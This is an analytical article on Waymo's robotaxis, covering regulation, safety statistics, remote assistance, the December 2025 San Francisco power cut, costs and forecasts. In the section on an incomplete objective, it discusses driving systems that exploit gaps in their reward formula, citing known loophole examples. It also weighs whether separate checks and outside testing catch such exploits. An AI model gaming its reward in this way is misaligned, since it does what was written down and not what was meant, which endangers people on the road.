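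NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, and how many times each car had driven through a school zone. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The number of school-zone trips would be especially useful, and a count of the stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered would similarly help in judging the school-bus fix. Missy Cummings has asked for the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

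When the NTSB published its preliminary report on 3 March, it had not yet determined a probable cause. Reuters mentioned NHTSA's investigation in a report carried by The Straits Times on 9 November but gave no outcome.

### What regulators require before deployment

In the United States, Waymo did not have to show a federal regulator how its software would behave beside a school queue. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can act afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards needs an exemption. NHTSA has granted one to Amazon's Zoox for its purpose-built robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). States decide who may operate, and California requires permits for testing and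 for deployment.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach, requiring the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it goes into use. A service without a driver also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots before then.

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A national authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence, audits how the company manages safety, and arranges tests of the vehicle. The newer United Nations regulation also relies on a safety case and audits. The regulation matters less in the United States and China, which don't belong to the UN agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

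China's ministries select manufacturers for a national pilot programme, while cities issue permits for particular streets. Companies move in stages from closed courses to road tests and then to carrying passengers. National rules from 2021 set a minimum of 240 hours or 1,000 km of road tests in an area before trial services start there. A regulator can find obvious faults from that much testing but can learn almost nothing about rare events.

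| Jurisdiction | Who approves a driverless service | Main evidence required in advance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal approval of the driving software; some states issue permits | Manufacturer's own certification of the vehicle; state rules vary |
| United Kingdom | National government, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers |
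| EU and UN system | A national approval authority; local permission to operate may also be necessary | Safety case or similar documents, audits, track and road tests |
| China | City authorities, alongside a national pilot programme | Closed-course tests, then supervised driving on the roads |

Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether a driver should be judged only on what they do once a child appears, or also on how fast they approach a line of parents' cars outside a school. The British standard of a "careful and competent" driver doesn't settle this. Waymo's car in Santa Monica would probably pass the narrower test, but to show that it passed the broader one, the company would need evidence that it can't get from its model of an attentive human.

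## The arguments that self-driving cars cannot work, and the replies

Koopman wants robotaxis to drive more carefully past schools, but other critics doubt that self-driving cars can work at all, which could mean any of four things:

1. No car can drive without a human anywhere.
2. No car can drive everywhere a human can.
3. Nobody can show that such a car is safer than human drivers.
4. Nobody can run such cars at a profit.

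The scale of Waymo's service is strong evidence against the claim that no car can drive without a human anywhere. Earlier in 2026 the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and has expanded to 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from the state regulator's data that California alone had about 357,000 rides a week in September.

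Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but outsiders have estimated it. The 2025 figures below come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), and the 2026 figures are Bloomberg's, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

| City | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 |
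| Austin | 100 | Over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 |

Waymo's American rivals are far behind. Zoox carried its first paying passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, and its San Francisco rides were still free, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Zoox's filings for the second quarter list 50,433 driverless trips in California (Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*), about 1% of Waymo's total. A California official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state.

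All these companies have staff who help the cars remotely. Waymo has shown that a car can operate with no human driver on board, but nobody has shown that a fleet can run without human help.

No company claims to have a car that can drive everywhere a human can. Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer of 2026, but it stopped the driverless ones again in November after California suspended them there. Denver, where the service opened in September, gets plenty of snow, but the cars had not yet been through a full winter there. The limits do change, though. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced new territory of that size in five areas in October. A taxi company can choose its streets, so it can run a useful service without reaching Level 5.

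### Rare situations never run out

Koopman's arithmetic about the long tail suggests an argument that testing can never make a driverless car safe. The argument assumes that streets will always produce situations engineers did not foresee, and that a car will do something dangerous when it meets one. Koopman doesn't draw that conclusion, and he puts some hope in remote assistance.

The best reply accepts that surprises never run out but denies that each one is dangerous. A car doesn't have to understand a strange scene if it can notice that the scene is strange, then stop or ask for help. Let $u$ be the number of surprises per million miles, $m$ the share that the car fails to notice, and $h$ the chance that an unnoticed surprise injures somebody. If the car handles the others safely, then

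$$\text{injury crashes from surprises per million miles} = u \times m \times h.$$

With a surprise every 10,000 miles, $u$ is 100. If the car misses one surprise in ten, and one in 20 of the missed surprises injures somebody, surprises cause 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 from all causes for human drivers. But if the car misses nine in ten, surprises alone cause 4.5, and the car is worse than a human driver.

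So the argument depends on how good the car is at noticing. The Uber car in Tempe and the Waymo that killed KitKat show that cars sometimes fail at this. On the streets in the comparison, surprises can't have caused more than Waymo's 0.67 reported injury crashes per million miles, because that rate already includes them. But the rate can't be used to limit estimates of the harm from an event that has not happened yet, such as a major earthquake in a city full of robotaxis.

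### Common sense and a FedEx truck

In November 2025, a FedEx driver was loading a nine-foot pallet outside the San Francisco house of Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence for 50 years. The pallet stuck out past the side of the truck, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up, but it tried again within a minute, and then a third time. It then turned round and left. Brooks guesses that a remote assistant told it where to go. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round at once.

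The story supports one premise of a common argument, that handling some scenes requires understanding what people are doing and why. The other premises are that this understanding requires something like general intelligence, and that a car without it can't drive safely. Missy Cummings's remark that self-driving cars "don't have a memory" is a narrower complaint, about an ability that engineers could add.

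Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence against the premise that safe driving needs general intelligence. Its cars don't understand a FedEx delivery the way a person does, yet they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Human drivers have common sense, but they also get drunk and look at their phones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* includes an incident in which a pickup truck fell off a bridge.

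The same review describes a case where more understanding would have helped. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still would have been right in the Cruise crash, where the woman was under the car, but most drivers with a wheel on somebody's foot would work out within seconds that they had to move.

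Remote assistance is supposed to supply this kind of judgement, so a company can rely on people's common sense instead of building it into the car, but eight minutes is a long time to wait for their help.

### An objective that nobody can finish writing

A third argument is that nobody can write down everything that matters in driving, that a strong learning system will exploit whatever is left out of the formula it is trained on, and that this behaviour will reach the road. The loopholes that Krakovna, Zhu and their colleagues describe suggest this argument, but none of these researchers concludes that driverless cars are impossible.

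Nobody seriously disputes that the reward formula will be incomplete. Traffic law is incomplete too, which is why Britain's standard falls back on what a "careful and competent" driver would do. Developers can reply that the bad behaviour need not reach the road, because the formula is only one of several things that determine how a car drives. Imitation keeps the planner close to human driving, a separate layer can block a trajectory, and engineers test each version before release.

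These checks help less if they have the same gaps as the formula. If three independent checks each miss a fault 10% of the time, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the engineers who forgot to penalise wrong-way driving also forgot to test for it, the extra checks will not catch the fault. This is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the tests, but it does not prove that the cars cannot work.

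### Safety without proof

People who say that nobody can prove self-driving cars safe usually cite Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, the company has changed the software, so the evidence is always about an earlier version.

Waymo can answer that it doesn't need to start again with every release. It adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Over that distance, human drivers would have about 188 injury crashes, and Waymo at its usual rate would have about 34. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the count would rise to about 67, far outside the usual variation of about six in either direction. A quarter is therefore long enough to catch a release that causes many more injuries.

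Fifty million miles is far too few to assess the risk of deaths, since human drivers would average only about half a death over that distance. No company can provide proof about deaths for each release. Regulators don't require such proof from human drivers either, and license them after a short test.

Some critics accept Waymo's figures but think its cars should be held to a higher standard. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reports that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professional drivers, or with people driving responsibly, than with everyone on the road. This is an argument about how safe the cars should be, and it is no reason to think that they can't meet the higher standard.

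### How often the cars get help

Brooks says that when he made his predictions in 2018, a self-driving car meant one that needed no further human input once it had a destination. He argues that all robotaxis fall short of that because they rely on remote staff to get them out of trouble. "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS," he wrote about Cruise, and he assumed the same of Waymo.

Waymo argues that a car can rely on people for advice and still drive itself. Its agents answer the car's questions, and the car decides whether to use the answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, too few to drive the fleet by remote control.

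The companies have been much less open about how often the cars get help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them that month, and none gave a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The driverless-truck company Aurora said the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 161,824 stops in California in which remote assistance helped a car. That is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. Brooks had written that people believed remote assistance happened every few miles. Both figures could be right, because a car can also request help while moving. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

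Waymo also says in the letter that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile. The rate of assisted stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and stops are only some of the requests, but Waymo has published nothing that would let outsiders check its claim.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Messages take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent takes several seconds to answer, but it would matter for driving by remote control, which Tesla allows its staff to do at up to 10 mph. A more reasonable concern is that agents abroad may not know American traffic rules, although the agent who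 gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

Koopman dismisses the dispute over what to call these workers. He argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers of some kind, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together (Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). On that view, dependence on remote assistance is no reason to discount Waymo's crash record, because the cars had that help available throughout the miles the record covers. The same applies to detailed maps and limited areas. The record is evidence about cars with all these supports, and doesn't show how they would perform without them.

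### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco removed one of these supports. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco and suspended the service that evening, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

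Dark traffic lights are an ordinary problem, and Waymo had a rule for them. Its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, so some cars sat waiting and added to the congestion.

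On an ordinary day the agents have time to spare. If the whole fleet stopped for help as often as the California cars do, 4 million miles a week would produce about 117 assisted stops an hour, or fewer than two per agent. A power cut is different because hundreds of cars ask the same question at once. If cars send $a$ requests a minute and the agents can answer only $c$, then after $t$ minutes a new request has to wait

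$$W = \frac{(a - c)\,t}{c} \text{ minutes.}$$

Suppose the agents can answer 30 requests a minute. Waits are short if 20 requests arrive each minute, but if 40 arrive, 300 are unanswered after half an hour and the next car waits ten minutes. A fleet of 1,000 cars produces 40 requests a minute if each car sends only one every 25 minutes.

Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars also made the jam worse by blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each car as a separate problem. A thousand human drivers also cause delays when traffic lights are out, but unlike the cars, they don't all have to wait for the same 70 people.

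The main weakness in the reply that a car can always stop or ask for help is that stopping is not always safe. It is safe for one confused car at the kerb, but much less so for hundreds of cars in traffic lanes while fire engines are trying to get through. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) that more than 60 Waymos had to be moved out of the way. San Francisco's transport and emergency agencies reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

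Smith thinks a car that waits for help counts as Level 4 if it keeps driving safely or reaches a stable stop in the meantime. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human would not, he thinks it is arguably better labelled Level 3, which means a system that needs a human ready to take over. Aurora says that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their requests for help. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. But Waymo attributes the trouble in December to slow answers, and its account doesn't explain why the waiting cars stayed in the road.

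At a regulator's meeting in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). The company later chose to disclose its data on the stoppages.

Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars when an area has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks objects that this solves the problem by removing a safety check. Whether he is right depends on how often the check changed what a car did, which Waymo has not published. If it prevented one dangerous decision in every 1,000 crossings, dropping it would mean seven such decisions on a day like that Saturday. If the agents nearly always agreed with the car, the check mostly caused delays.

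The change would help less after an earthquake, which could block roads and cut mobile networks as well as power. Waymo could prepare by simulating a whole city's fleet with no remote assistance and counting the cars that end up in traffic lanes. Smith and Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning with local officials that covers lost communications and overwhelmed staff. After December, it is hard to see a good argument against such planning.

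### Can anyone make money from this?

Brooks's current doubts are mostly about money. Robotaxis were supposed to be cheap because they have no driver to pay. If they need a lot of human help, the company has to pay for that instead, so he expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether they make a profit.

Remote assistance appears to be a small part of the cost, judging by Waymo's own figures. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes a ride, or about $1.20 if an agent costs $40 an hour. A driver at the same rate would cost $10 for a 15-minute trip, not counting the time between passengers.

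Other workers clean the cars, charge them and tow them away. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door a passenger left open. Even if one ride in 100 needed this, it would add only 20 cents to the average cost of a ride.

Empty driving looks like a bigger problem. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Each ride therefore took about 8.2 miles of driving, up from 6.7. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory. In either case, empty driving could fall again.

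The price of the car matters for the same reason. If a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts five years, the car adds about $2.90 to the cost of each ride at 19 rides a day, roughly Waymo's average in February. At half as many rides, it adds about $5.80.

Some of the costs fall on cities. The Los Angeles Times reports that Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping Waymo passengers in the first nine months of service, and that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Smith told the paper that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. "Massively" seems too strong for one unnecessary call every three days, though the power cut was a much larger burden. A city could charge the companies for these calls, which would add little to the price of a ride.

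None of this shows that Waymo makes a profit, because Waymo publishes its rides and miles but not its costs. Michael Brous, Lyft's finance chief, said in November that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully because of hardware, regulation, operations and a backlash against artificial intelligence (Sriram, in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). Lyft looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville for a fee per available car, so it can earn money there even if Waymo does not. The public evidence does less to settle whether anyone can run robotaxis at a profit than it does to settle the other arguments that self-driving cars cannot work.

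### Failed forecasts on both sides

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

Elon Musk's recent forecasts for Tesla's robotaxis were also too optimistic. In October 2025 he said that the fleet in Austin, originally 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November the target was to double the fleet to about 60. He also wanted the service to operate in six more areas by the end of 2025, including Phoenix and Miami, but Brooks found that it was operating in none of them.

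Missed dates do not show that the cars will never arrive, as some people conclude. Waymo's service arrived late and now gives half a million rides a week. Missed dates are better evidence against the same person's next forecast. There is good reason to doubt Musk's dates, but less reason to doubt Waymo's, because Brooks himself credits the company with keeping its promises about new cities.

Sceptics have also been wrong. In January, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was fair in the case of Cruise, but within months Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and it has since grown tenfold.

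In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations before 2032, even within a limited part of one big American city. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he doesn't count his prediction as plainly wrong, because Waymo uses remote staff. That seems a generous reading of his own prediction, since he didn't mention remote staff in 2018. The word "arbitrary" gives him a better defence, because Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

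His prediction that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 is holding up better. When he reviewed it in January 2026, Waymo was in five cities and planned to double that during the year, and he thought it unlikely to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15 markets, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, or less if a market such as the Bay Area counts as several cities.

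Brooks, who once argued that the technology was out of reach, now writes that Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding". He also writes that if both Waymo and Zoox fail, the effort to build self-driving cars will stop in the United States. Waymo's next promises with set dates are for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español.
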